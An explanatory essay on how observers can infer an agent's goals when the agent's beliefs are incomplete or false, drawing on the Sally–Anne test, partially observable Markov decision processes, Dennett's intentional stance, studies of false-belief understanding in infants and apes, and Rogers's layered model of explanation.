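# Explaining behaviour by goals when the agent's beliefs are incomplete or false

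## Beliefs, goals and the world they concern

Explaining an action by a goal means naming the outcome the agent was trying to bring about. The explanation must also say what the agent believed, because agents act on their beliefs about the world. When those beliefs are incomplete or false, an observer who judges the action against the facts can attribute the wrong goal to the agent, or no goal at all.

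The standard illustration is the Sally–Anne test, a short scene that psychologists play with dolls. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. She will look in the basket, because she has no way of knowing that the marble was moved. When asked where she will look, children younger than four or five usually say the box, where the marble is. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used the test to find out whether autistic children can attribute beliefs to other people. They took the method from an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner.

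A child in the test hears what Sally wants and has to predict what she does. An observer of real behaviour sees Sally open the basket and has to work out why. Perhaps she wants the marble and believes it is in the basket (the marble explanation). Or perhaps she wants an empty container for her crayons and knows the marble is now in the box (the empty-container explanation). People who have heard the story dismiss the empty-container explanation because the narrator has told them what Sally wants. But it is fairly plausible to someone who knows only what she did and where the marble really is, because it implies that Sally gets what she wanted, whereas the marble explanation implies that she doesn't.

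### The two-box example

Computer scientists often model such a situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the transitions, which give the state (or the probability of each state) that follows each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Morgan Rogers (2022), in *Goal-directedness*, represents the process as a graph, with states as points and transitions as arrows between them.

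Modelling Sally's situation requires four states. In two of them, she has not yet acted, and the marble is in either the basket or the box. In the other two, she has opened a container and found either the marble or nothing. Her two possible actions are opening the basket and opening the box. Anne moves the marble before the model starts, so in the true starting state it is in the box.

The simplest way to write down a goal is as a set of states. In *Focus*, Adam Shimi (2020) turns such a set into a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state, by giving 1 to the states in the set and 0 to the rest. If Sally wants her marble, the state in which she has found it gets 1. If she wants an empty container, the state in which she has found nothing gets 1. Other reward functions also use values in between, so a chess player's might place a draw somewhere between a win and a loss.

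A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. "Always open the basket" is a policy. So is "open whichever container holds the marble", but Sally cannot follow it because she cannot see through the lids. As Rogers points out, the usual assumption in basic Markov decision processes is that the agent knows which state it is in and where its actions can take it. That is reasonable for chess but not for Sally, so the example must also include her belief. There are richer ways to model missing and mistaken knowledge, but a single number is enough here. Let p be the probability Sally assigns to the marble being in the basket.

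Suppose that she wants the marble and that p is 0.9. Given her beliefs, opening the basket has an expected reward of 0.9 and opening the box has an expected reward of 0.1. Now suppose that she wants an empty container and that p is 0.1, because she watched Anne through the window. The expected reward of each action is the same as before.

Real agents do not always choose what is best by their own beliefs and goal. A rationality parameter, usually written β, measures how reliably they do. In the common version, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the better action. For Sally this gives:

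| Goal | Belief p | Expected reward, basket | Expected reward, box | Chance of opening the basket, β = 1 | Chance of opening the basket, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Marble | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Empty container | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Empty container | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

A marble-seeker who puts p at 0.9 and a container-seeker who puts it at 0.1 are indistinguishable at every value of β, and proofs show that this ambiguity extends well beyond the two-box case. The table also allows for the possibility that Sally wants the marble and is fairly sure that it is in the box, but opens the basket by mistake, which happens almost a third of the time at β = 1.

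### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the practice of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires the intentional stance. He set out the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and *True Believers* (1981) describes it as a procedure. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then expects it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that assumption where the agent falls short. The alternatives are to predict from physics (the physical stance) or from a thing's design (the design stance), which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Dennett also holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense of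 the word, but one can use the procedure without accepting that.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to start by assuming that the agent believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within reach. Sally's experience includes putting the marble in the basket but not Anne's moving it. Dennett holds that false beliefs and peculiar desires both need special explanation, which is easier to give if Sally wants the marble. Her false belief then has to be explained, and she was out of the room when Anne moved the marble. If she wants an empty container instead, we have to explain both how she learned of the move and what she wants with an empty basket. This is a good reason to prefer the marble explanation, but it relies on knowing where Sally has been and what people generally want. An observer of an unfamiliar animal or a new machine may know neither.

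### Trying and succeeding

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains or predicts a system's behaviour better than other explanations do. A goal-directed system can still fail to reach its goal. Shimi gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It would lose consistently to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo had stopped playing to win. Rogers shows that inferring goals from outcomes alone can give the wrong goal. A chess player who loses most games fits the goal of losing better than the goal of winning, and a wasp that drowns in a sugar-water trap fits the goal of getting into the trap. Rogers therefore includes the agent's limits in the explanation along with its goal. For example, the wasp wants sugar but overestimates its chances of getting out again.

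Similarly, Sally looks into an empty basket and fails to get the marble. Her behaviour is compatible with ignorance (she didn't see Anne move it), with poor reasoning (she saw Anne move it but mixed up the containers), and with not wanting the marble at all.

A system can also be competent without trying to achieve a goal. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One searches ahead for the move with the best guaranteed result, and the other looks up each position in a fixed table of good moves. They play equally well until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program now loses to any minimally competent opponent.

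Philosophers of biology have also met this difficulty, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls the problem of failure. Several mid-twentieth-century theorists defined goal-directed systems as those that reach an outcome from different starting points and make up for disturbances along the way, as a falcon does when its prey swerves. This definition is hard to apply when the system doesn't reach its goal. Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges, where the crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. An obvious repair is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse did appear. For Sally, the matching question is which container she would open if Anne had left the marble alone. She would still open the basket if she wanted the marble, but she would open the box if she wanted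 the empty container and knew where the marble was. Tugby doubts that this repair can yield a full definition of goal-directedness, since the most obvious versions either meet counterexamples or become trivial. It looks more promising as a way of telling two particular goals apart.

Effort is hard to measure separately from success. Shimi's proposed measure, which he calls focus, is based on reinforcement learning, the training of a program by trial and error on a reward function. A system's focus on a goal is how close its policy comes to any policy that such training could produce for that goal. These include the poor policies from short runs, so a weak Go player can count as fully focused on winning. But a run with no training returns the policy it started with, so without some minimum amount of training, every policy would count as focused on every goal. Shimi suggested a minimum, but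 said in the discussion under the essay that he no longer believed in it. He also allows that some competence may be necessary, since a player can be so bad that whether it is trying to win is debatable.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure performance relative to ability. With "return" for the sum of rewards, their formula is:

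goal-directedness = (agent's average return − random return) / (best average return with the agent's capabilities − random return)

A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of whatever capabilities it has, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose Sally gets a reward of 1 for finding the marble. Opening a container at random earns 0.5 on average, and she earned 0. Someone who can see into both containers earns 1, and against that standard her score is (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1, as though she were avoiding the marble. If the scene repeats daily and Anne moves the marble one day in ten, Sally averages 0.9 by always trying the basket. Nobody who had been out of the room could do better, so the proper standard is 0.9 and her score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.

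The drawback is that the observer must already know the goal and must measure the agent's capabilities separately. Everitt and colleagues could do both because they set the tasks. In one, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, using an instrument that gave noisy readings of each block's height. A separate task measured how accurately the same model could estimate a height when that was its only job. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few readings. A model that picks the wrong blocks because it does not know their heights has failed through ignorance, but ignorance is a weaker excuse when the model could have measured again.

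### False by whose account

An observer who calls Sally's belief false is comparing it with their own description of the world, the reference model (Rogers's "base model"). The description they suppose Sally is acting on is the attributed model (Rogers's "explainer model"). In the story the reference model is certain to be right because the narrator vouches for it, but outside stories it can be wrong. If Anne had put the marble back in the basket while nobody was watching, Sally's belief would be true, and an observer who still thought the marble was in the box would be trying to explain an error she had not made.

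Rogers describes a stranger case, an imaginary chess program called Shallow Green. Its play looks full of blunders, partly because it treats its two knights as different pieces. After many games, a puzzled spectator might realise that Shallow Green is expertly playing a slightly different game, in which it matters which knight is which and which way each is facing. Only the spectator's reference model has changed, but moves that had looked like mistakes now serve a simple goal. Rogers concludes that any assessment of an agent depends on the choice of reference model, and that it is prudent to look at how the assessment changes between models. That seems right, though reference models are not all equally good, since some will predict Shallow Green's next move better than others.

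An observer has a record of actions, a reference model that may be faulty, and usually no direct view of the agent's beliefs, which may also be wrong. What can the observer conclude about the agent's goal?

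## Why an explanation by goals needs beliefs

An observer who is unsure what Sally believes might try to predict her behaviour from her goal and the facts alone. This works for a lot of behaviour. For example, someone holding the key to a locked door will probably unlock it, and we can predict this without considering her beliefs about the lock. In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) work out when this shortcut is good enough and when it fails, using a thought experiment about a scientist who has no concept of a mind and treats everything, including people, as moving objects.

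### The ball and the blob

A scientist releases a ball at the top of a rugged slope, at a chosen angle and speed. Within five seconds it drops out of one of two chutes, which are 10 cm apart. A small blob on the floor below always starts from the same place. In more than nine trials out of ten, the blob is directly under the chute the ball comes out of within five seconds of the release. The scientist knows where the blob finishes and that it never exceeds a certain speed, but she has no record of its path.

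She now wants to predict which half of the floor the blob will be on after three seconds, and she can do so by working backwards from where it will be at five seconds. Suppose its top speed is 2 cm per second (McGregor and Chrisley leave the number open). A blob that will be under the left chute at five seconds can be at most 4 cm from it at three seconds. The line that divides the floor is 5 cm from the chute, so the blob must already be on the left. The scientist has used a later event to predict an earlier one, much as other people do when they predict behaviour from goals, without knowing anything about the blob's insides.

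The method also works when the blob and the ball are not perfectly reliable. Suppose that half the releases are "left releases", which send the ball left 99 times in 100, and that the blob finishes under the ball nine times in ten across all releases. After a left release, the blob can go right only if it misses the ball or the ball goes astray. The probability of a left release followed by either is at most 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. Since left releases have a probability of 0.5, the probability of a left release after which the blob goes left is at least 0.5 − 0.11 = 0.39. So the blob goes left after at least 0.39 / 0.5 = 78% of left releases. The true figure is probably higher, because this calculation allows for all of the blob's misses to follow left releases.

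The angle and speed of the release determine where the ball comes out, so in principle the scientist could predict where the blob goes from these alone. But the slope is so uneven that the angles and speeds that send the ball left look like an arbitrary list of numbers. It is much simpler to say that the blob goes where the ball comes out. If every ball released to the left came out on the left, she could describe the blob's behaviour just as simply without mentioning where the ball comes out.

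None of this requires a belief. For all the scientist knows, something like magnetism draws the blob to the ball.

### The hidden magnet

The scientist then changes the experiment. She releases the ball so that it would normally come out of chute 1. A door closes the front of the box that holds the slope, and she switches on a magnetic field inside that diverts the ball to chute 2. The box is lined with lead and hangs from a few cables in a vacuum, so she has good reason to think that neither the field nor the diverted ball can affect the blob. Where will the blob be after three seconds?

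The blob can respond only to what reaches it, and that is the same as in an ordinary trial where the ball comes out of chute 1. It should therefore head for chute 1, even though in earlier trials it nearly always ended up where the ball did, which this time would be on the side of chute 2. McGregor and Chrisley suppose that it does head for chute 1, and that the scientist predicts this correctly. To do so, she has to imagine that nobody switched on the field and ask what would put the blob under the ball in that case.

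They contrast two rules for predicting an agent:

- Expect it to act in ways that will bring about its goal in the actual world.
- Expect it to act in ways that would bring about its goal if its beliefs were true.

The rules give the same prediction when the agent's beliefs are true, which is why the shortcut of using only the first rule often works. When the magnet diverts the ball, an observer who takes this shortcut will either predict the wrong chute or conclude that the blob wasn't following the ball.

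McGregor and Chrisley then state three conditions that together justify the second rule:

1. From certain starting conditions, the system tends to behave in a way that brings about a particular outcome.
2. At some point along the way, the most practical way to predict its behaviour is from the starting conditions and the outcome together.
3. Something can happen that prevents the outcome if the system carries on as before, but that cannot affect the system's behaviour until it is too late.

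The first two conditions justify talk of something like a goal, and the third justifies adding something like a false belief. In the Sally–Anne story, Anne's moving the marble while Sally is out of the room meets the third condition. McGregor and Chrisley claim only that the conditions are sufficient, and they offer a heuristic argument, not a rigorous proof. They take no position on whether the blob has beliefs.

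The argument covers only false beliefs that come from assuming things are as they usually are, given what the agent has sensed so far. Sally's belief is of this kind, but the argument doesn't cover someone who misremembers what she saw or draws a silly conclusion from it. It also requires the observer to know what the agent can sense. If the box leaked and the blob could track the ball through the wall, the blob would go to chute 2, and an observer who didn't know about the leak might well attribute some other goal to the blob.

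### Markers and mistakes

Many living things are in the blob's position. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that a goal-directed action is usually started or stopped by a marker, a physical sign that normally goes with the thing the action is for, rather than by that thing itself. Blood clotting is their main example. Its goal is to prevent dangerous blood loss, but platelets, the cells that help form a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen, which they normally meet only when a blood vessel is damaged. The same sequence can turn up on a fatty plaque inside an artery that has no injury. The platelets then form a clot that can block the artery.

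Markers also stop actions. A full stomach is one of the signals that end a meal. Nutrients can take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would eat far too much.

Someone who inferred goals from results might say that the clot's goal was to block the artery. Matthen and Levy (1984) raised this problem for an earlier theory of goal-directedness, using autoimmune disease as their example. They argued that if the immune system attacks the body's own cells, the theory implies that destroying those cells is the system's goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the system's goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that it attacks the body's cells by mistake because they carry markers it cannot tell from those of an infection.

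They think clotting is goal-directed but plainly involves nothing like a belief, so a definition of goal-directedness should not require one. That seems right, but to explain the clot in the uninjured artery, we still have to mention the marker as well as the goal, just as we have to mention Sally's belief as well as her wish for the marble.

Some markers are closer to beliefs than the platelets' marker is. The worm *C. elegans* finds food by smell, and some harmful bacteria smell like food. Worms that approach these bacteria can learn from the experience to avoid the smell, whereas platelets cannot learn in this way. The bacteria haven't changed and the worm still needs to eat, so the natural explanation is that the smell now indicates something different to it.

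### Infants and visible obstacles

Human infants may begin with the first of McGregor and Chrisley's rules. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, studied how infants interpret the movements of simple shapes. In the main animation, a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Once the infants had got used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle. The small circle then either jumped as before or went straight to the large one. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen that movement many times.

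*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same result at nine months. The result disappeared in a control experiment where the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump was never necessary. In another experiment, 12-month-olds worked out a goal that they never saw achieved. A large ball chased a small one and had to go round a barrier because the gap was too narrow for it. When the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour.

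In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) propose that infants relate an action to its outcome and the physical constraints. The outcome counts as the goal if the action is the most sensible way to reach it given those constraints. The infant doesn't need to attribute anything to the circle's mind, because she can use what she sees herself. Csibra and Gergely admit they cannot rule out that infants also attribute desires to the circle, but they think the simpler account is enough to explain these results.

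Explaining an action by its goal and the real constraints is not enough when the agent has a false belief, because the action is then no longer sensible given those constraints. To keep treating the agent as sensible, the child has to imagine a fictional world in which the action would be a good idea, and suppose that the agent takes that world to be real. Csibra and Gergely compare this to the invention of imaginary numbers, which allowed mathematicians to take the square root of any real number. The scientist does the same thing when she predicts what the blob will do by imagining that nobody switched on the magnet.

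### When children attribute false beliefs

Psychologists have tested this step directly since Wimmer and Perner's *Beliefs about beliefs* (1983). In their puppet play, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to another one while he is out. The children had to point to where Maxi would look. None of the three-year-olds got this right in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of those between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies of this kind and found that children are right about half the time at three years and eight months. Younger children mostly do worse than chance, because they choose the object's real location. McGregor and Chrisley point out that someone who used only goals would make the same mistake, expecting Sally to go to the box that has the marble in it because she usually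 ends up with what she wants.

*Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions* (2021) tested 160 children aged three to five. Their understanding of false beliefs about another person's feelings developed in parallel with their understanding of false beliefs about where an object is.

A child might understand Maxi's mistake but be unable to handle the question, so researchers have designed tests that use no words. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-olds a woman whose toy had moved to another box without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached for the box that held the toy, as if they had expected her to reach for the other one. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) recorded where two-year-olds looked just before an actor with a false belief reached for an object. Of the 20 children, 17 looked first at the place where she would have expected it to be.

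Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) studied how infants helped an adult who was trying to open a box that had held her toy. Someone had moved the toy to another box. When she had not seen the move, 18-month-olds tended to fetch her the toy. When she had seen it, they tended to help her open the empty box. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) write that the infants apparently attributed different goals to her depending on what she had seen. The infants seem to have used her beliefs about where the toy was to work out whether she wanted the toy or wanted to open the empty box.

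Many of these results have been hard to replicate. Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original materials, and two of the original authors took part. Only about half of the children looked in the right place even when the actor's belief made no difference to what she would do, so the test can't show whether children anticipate actions based on false beliefs. Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate the helping study. Kulke and Rakoczy (2018) reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies that used wordless tests and found that failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones.

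In response, researchers on both sides of the dispute designed a new test together, and 47 laboratories ran it. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers and 703 adults, who watched a cartoon in which one character chases another through a tunnel that forks towards two boxes. The character being chased hides in one box and then switches to the other. The chaser either sees the switch or is away when it happens, and then enters the tunnel. The researchers measured which exit the viewers looked at while the chaser was out of sight.

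Adults reacted differently depending on whether the chaser had seen the switch, but toddlers did not show the expected difference. The toddlers had correctly anticipated the chaser in the warm-up trials, where neither character did anything unexpected. So they could follow the chase, but there was no clear sign that they took account of what the chaser knew. This result is inconclusive, according to the full manuscript in Zimmer's (2025) thesis, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, because the cartoon was more complicated than a test of knowledge and ignorance has to be. The added complexity came from the researchers' plan to use the same cartoon later to test false beliefs.

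Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, offers another reason why toddlers might do badly on wordless tests. Most of these tests show a stranger looking for an object, and even adults rarely have much reason to care what the stranger believes. They have more reason to care when someone throws away a bag with another person's lunch in it, because whether the act was cruel depends on whether the person who threw it away thought the bag was empty.

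Even if infants reliably passed wordless tests of false belief, researchers could disagree about how they do it. Tadeusz Zawidzki (2011) argues that infants who pass are using an improved version of goal-based reasoning, without the concept of belief. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) suggest that children first learn to respond sensibly to a misinformed person in front of them, and only at preschool age learn to judge what that person believes. Children could also use a simpler strategy and assume that people who don't know where something is will look in the wrong place. With two containers, this gives the same answer as attributing a false belief. Adding a third, empty container would help to tell the two strategies apart, because only a false belief explains why Sally goes to the basket and not to the other empty container.

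### Apes

For years the evidence suggested that apes understand what others know but not what others falsely believe. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) had chimpanzees compete for hidden food. The chimpanzees considered whether their rival had seen where the food was, but not whether the rival had been misled about its location.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) got a different result by tracking apes' eyes. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films in which a man chased a person in an ape costume, who hid in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure switched to the other haystack and then ran off. When the man came back, most of the apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he had last seen the figure. The figure was in neither haystack by then, so the apes can't have been looking at its real hiding place.

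The apes may have learned only that people search where they last saw something. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) tried to make this rule less useful by giving some apes an opaque barrier and others a barrier that looked the same from a distance but was see-through close up. The apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind a similar barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes whose own barrier had been opaque expected him to search in the wrong place. They must have used their own experience to work out what he could see. It is less clear whether this amounts to attributing a belief, because a false belief and an out-of-date view lead to the same search.

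### The beliefs an agent ought to have

An observer who accepts that agents act on their beliefs still has to decide which beliefs to attribute to them. The earlier version of Dennett's rule was to start with the truths the agent needs and has had a chance to learn. He also says to attribute the beliefs the agent ought to have, given its senses, its need for information and its history. By "ought" he means the beliefs it would have if it were ideally suited to its surroundings. McGregor and Chrisley regard their argument as a weaker version of this, with a typical environment instead of an ideal one.

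The rule works well for Sally, who ought to believe that the marble is in the basket. Dennett adds that false beliefs usually come from true ones. Sally, for example, is right that she put the marble in the basket and that marbles do not move by themselves.

Stephen Stich objected, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981), that Dennett's rule leaves out a large class of ordinary errors. Sally's belief is false because of where she was, but people also form false beliefs by reasoning badly, which nobody ought to do. A rule that assumes ideal rationality doesn't describe people, and if Dennett assumes something less, he has to say how much less and in what ways.

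One case in their exchange is a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him 25 cents, and he hands back 11 instead of 13. He might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the price is 14 cents, or he might have no such belief and have picked up the wrong coins. Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that there may be no right answer about what the boy believes. When someone's thinking breaks down, explaining their behaviour by beliefs and desires stops working too. The observer then has to explain the mistake by how the boy's mind works, as an engineer explains a fault in a machine.

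Dennett is probably right that not every mistake comes from a specific false belief. But his reply doesn't help the observer predict mistakes, and it makes goals harder to infer. The boy gained two cents, so he may have been cheating. To rule that out, the observer needs to know roughly which mistakes children make in subtraction and how often. The rationality parameter can allow for occasional errors, but it treats them as random, and a child who has misunderstood how to subtract will make the same error every time.

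### The burglar who knew

Timothy Williamson thinks the usual focus on belief is a mistake for another reason. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he describes a burglar who spends all night searching a house, although the risk of being caught grows with every hour. Williamson explains the long search by saying that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. He argues that a merely true belief would explain it less well. Someone might have told the burglar that the diamond was under the bed when it was in a drawer. His belief that there was a diamond in the house would then have been true, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed. Knowledge does not rest on a false assumption of this kind, so the burglar is less likely to lose it as he searches and more likely to search all night.

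Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, reply that explanations by belief do just as well in such cases. A simple example supports them. Suppose two burglars are each 95% sure that the diamond is in the house. One thinks there is a 90% chance that it is under the bed and a 5% chance that it is elsewhere in the house. The other gives a 5% chance to each of 19 hiding places, one of which is under the bed. Both look under the bed first and find nothing. The first burglar's confidence that the diamond is in the house falls to 50%, while the second's is still almost 95%, and is still 90% after ten empty hiding places. Their different beliefs about where the diamond might be explain why the second burglar searches longer, and we do not have to ask which of them knew that it was in the house.

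Williamson could answer that observers rarely have such detailed information, and that "he knew" sums up a lot of it in two words. That is an advantage, and it may be one reason why many psychologists think children learn to attribute knowledge before they learn to attribute beliefs. But the advantage holds only while the agent is right. Suppose the burglar has excellent evidence that there is a diamond somewhere in the house, but the owner took it to the bank that afternoon. Like the magnet in the closed box, the trip to the bank has no effect on what he does until it is too late. He searches all night, as he would have if the diamond had been there, but he can't have known that it was there.

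## How to describe what an agent does not know or gets wrong

A single number was enough to describe Sally's belief because she was unsure about only one thing and right about everything else in the scene. Most agents are harder to describe because they may be unsure about many things at once, be mistaken about what their actions do, or fail to work out what follows from what they know. In *Goal-directedness*, Rogers shows how to record all of this in one explanation, built up in layers.

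### Five layers

Each layer defaults to what would be true of an ideal agent that saw the world exactly as the observer does. The explanation includes only the departures from these defaults.

| Layer | Default | What the explanation records |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The observer's own description of the world | Nothing, as long as every explanation uses the same one |
| Attributed model | Identical to the reference model | The changes that turn the reference model into the agent's |
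| Goal | A reward function on the reference model, carried over to the attributed model | The reward function, and any values for differences that only the agent sees |
| Knowledge | The agent knows which state it is in | What limits its information, and any bias in its probabilities |
| Reasoning | The agent picks the best action by its own goal and beliefs | Limits on how much it can work out, and any shortcuts it uses |

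The marble explanation of Sally's behaviour needs only two entries. She wants the marble, and she didn't see Anne move it.

Rogers wants explanations to be simple as well as accurate, which is why it matters to record only the departures. If an animal makes one mistake about berries, the explanation should add that mistake rather than describe the whole forest again. But Rogers had not yet decided how to measure complexity, so the scheme is better for organising explanations than for scoring them. An observer who is unsure which model to attribute to the agent can also assign probabilities to several.

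### Not knowing which state the world is in

An agent has limited knowledge if it has the right list of possible states and the right rules of change, but doesn't know which state it is in. The standard way to describe this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by adding two things to the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process:

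- a set of observations that the agent can make
- an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of making observation o when action a has led to state s′.

The agent no longer sees the state itself. It uses its past actions and observations to work out a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world could be in. Sally's p and 1 − p make up a belief state. In everyday language her belief is false, but in these terms she has limited knowledge, because she treats the true state as possible but gives it a low probability.

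Suppose the agent has belief state b, takes action a and observes o. Its new probability for state s′ is:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is the probability the agent should have given to ending up in s′ before making the observation. Multiplying by O accounts for how well the observation fits s′, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the agent does this correctly, its belief state holds everything in its history that bears on the present state, so it can forget the rest.

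Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in front of two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward's door earns 10 and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and indicates the right door 85% of the time. Suppose it starts at 50–50 and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the sum in the formula is still 0.5 for each door, and the new probability that the tiger is on the left is:

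(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again, which has a reward of −1. If the agent hears the tiger on the left a second time, the probability that the tiger is there rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7. When the game repeats indefinitely, with the tiger placed at random each time, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the door on the side where it heard the tiger less often.

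An observer who knows where the tiger is may forget that the agent doesn't. The agent repeatedly gives up reward to listen, which changes nothing behind the doors, and about three times in a hundred it opens the door with the tiger. To explain this by a goal alone, the observer would have to suppose that the agent enjoys listening and occasionally wants to open the tiger's door.

We can attribute a belief state to the agent without claiming that it stores probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues show that it could follow the best policy here just by keeping count of how far one side is ahead.

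Moving also changes what an agent believes. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares running from west to east, in which the third square is the goal and the others look alike. Each step goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way 10% of the time, and an agent that would hit the end of the corridor stays where it is. The agent starts in one of the three ordinary squares, without knowing which, and tries to step east. If it doesn't see the goal, it should assign a probability of 45% to being in the second square, 45% to the fourth and 10% to the first. After another step east without seeing the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 74%, so it makes sense to turn back west. If the agent is actually in the first square, it will walk into the wall, away from the goal it is trying to reach.

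### Attention, hearsay and bias

Some agents could observe any detail of their surroundings but have the time or memory for only a few. We can model such an agent by treating looking at something as an action. POMDPs allow this because they treat actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. The explanation must then account for where the agent looked as well as what it did afterwards.

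Second-hand information is harder to model. Rogers uses the game of liar's dice, in which players roll their dice in secret and take turns to make claims about all the dice on the table. Suppose an opponent has five hidden dice. The chance that at least one of them is a six is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. She now announces that there are a lot of sixes. If players say this 60% of the time when they have a six and 30% of the time when they don't, the chance that she has one rises to:

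(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.75

Her announcement works like a sensor, but its reliability depends on her honesty. We can work out a camera's resolution from its physical properties, but the 60% and 30% are guesses about another person. A listener who thought nobody bluffed would be certain she had a six.

An agent's probabilities can also be biased from the start. By default, an observer should attribute to the agent the probabilities that its information supports. In liar's dice, these follow from the number of dice. Where the agent's information is vaguer, Rogers suggests the maximum entropy distribution, the most evenly spread distribution that fits what the agent knows. But many people believe that a rare event becomes less likely just after it has happened. After a run of sixes, a player might put the chance of a six on each die at 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 6, which cuts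 the chance of at least one six among five dice from 60% to 41%. This player will challenge too many claims. An observer who assumes everyone calculates the odds correctly might think the player enjoys confrontation. Rogers would record both the correct distribution and the player's deviation from it.

### Getting the world itself wrong

In a POMDP, the belief state gives the true probabilities because the agent's rules for transitions and observations are correct. Suppose that the agent listening for the tiger believes its hearing is 85% reliable when it is really 65% reliable. It will still open a door as soon as it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, but it will avoid the tiger only 78% of the time and lose an average of 14.7 per opening. Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best policy with 65% reliable hearing is to wait until the difference is five. The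 agent updates its beliefs flawlessly and wants to avoid the tiger as much as ever, but an observer who knows how badly it hears will think it reckless.

This is an inaccurate belief, a mistake about how the world works and not just about which state it is in. Rogers describes such mistakes as changes to the graph of states and transitions. Suppose a graph of Sally's scene has separate points for finding her own marble, finding one of Anne's and finding nothing, with arrows for opening each container. The table shows four ways Sally's graph could differ from the observer's. The chess examples describe Shallow Green, the imaginary program that seems to blunder. All of them come from Rogers except the one for merged states.

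| Mistake | Change to the graph | Sally | Shallow Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged states | Two points become one | She can't tell her marble from Anne's | It ignores whether its king has already moved, which affects its right to castle |
| Split states | One point becomes two | She thinks it matters which way up her marble is lying | It treats its two knights as different pieces |
| Missing action | An arrow disappears | She thinks the box is nailed shut | It doesn't know about castling, a joint move of king and rook |
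| Mistaken outcome | An arrow leads to the wrong point | She thinks the marble will roll away if she opens the box | It is confused about where its pawn ends up after a special capture called en passant |

Arrows can split too. Shallow Green sometimes turns a knight around while moving it, and thinks this is a different move from moving the knight the same way without turning it.

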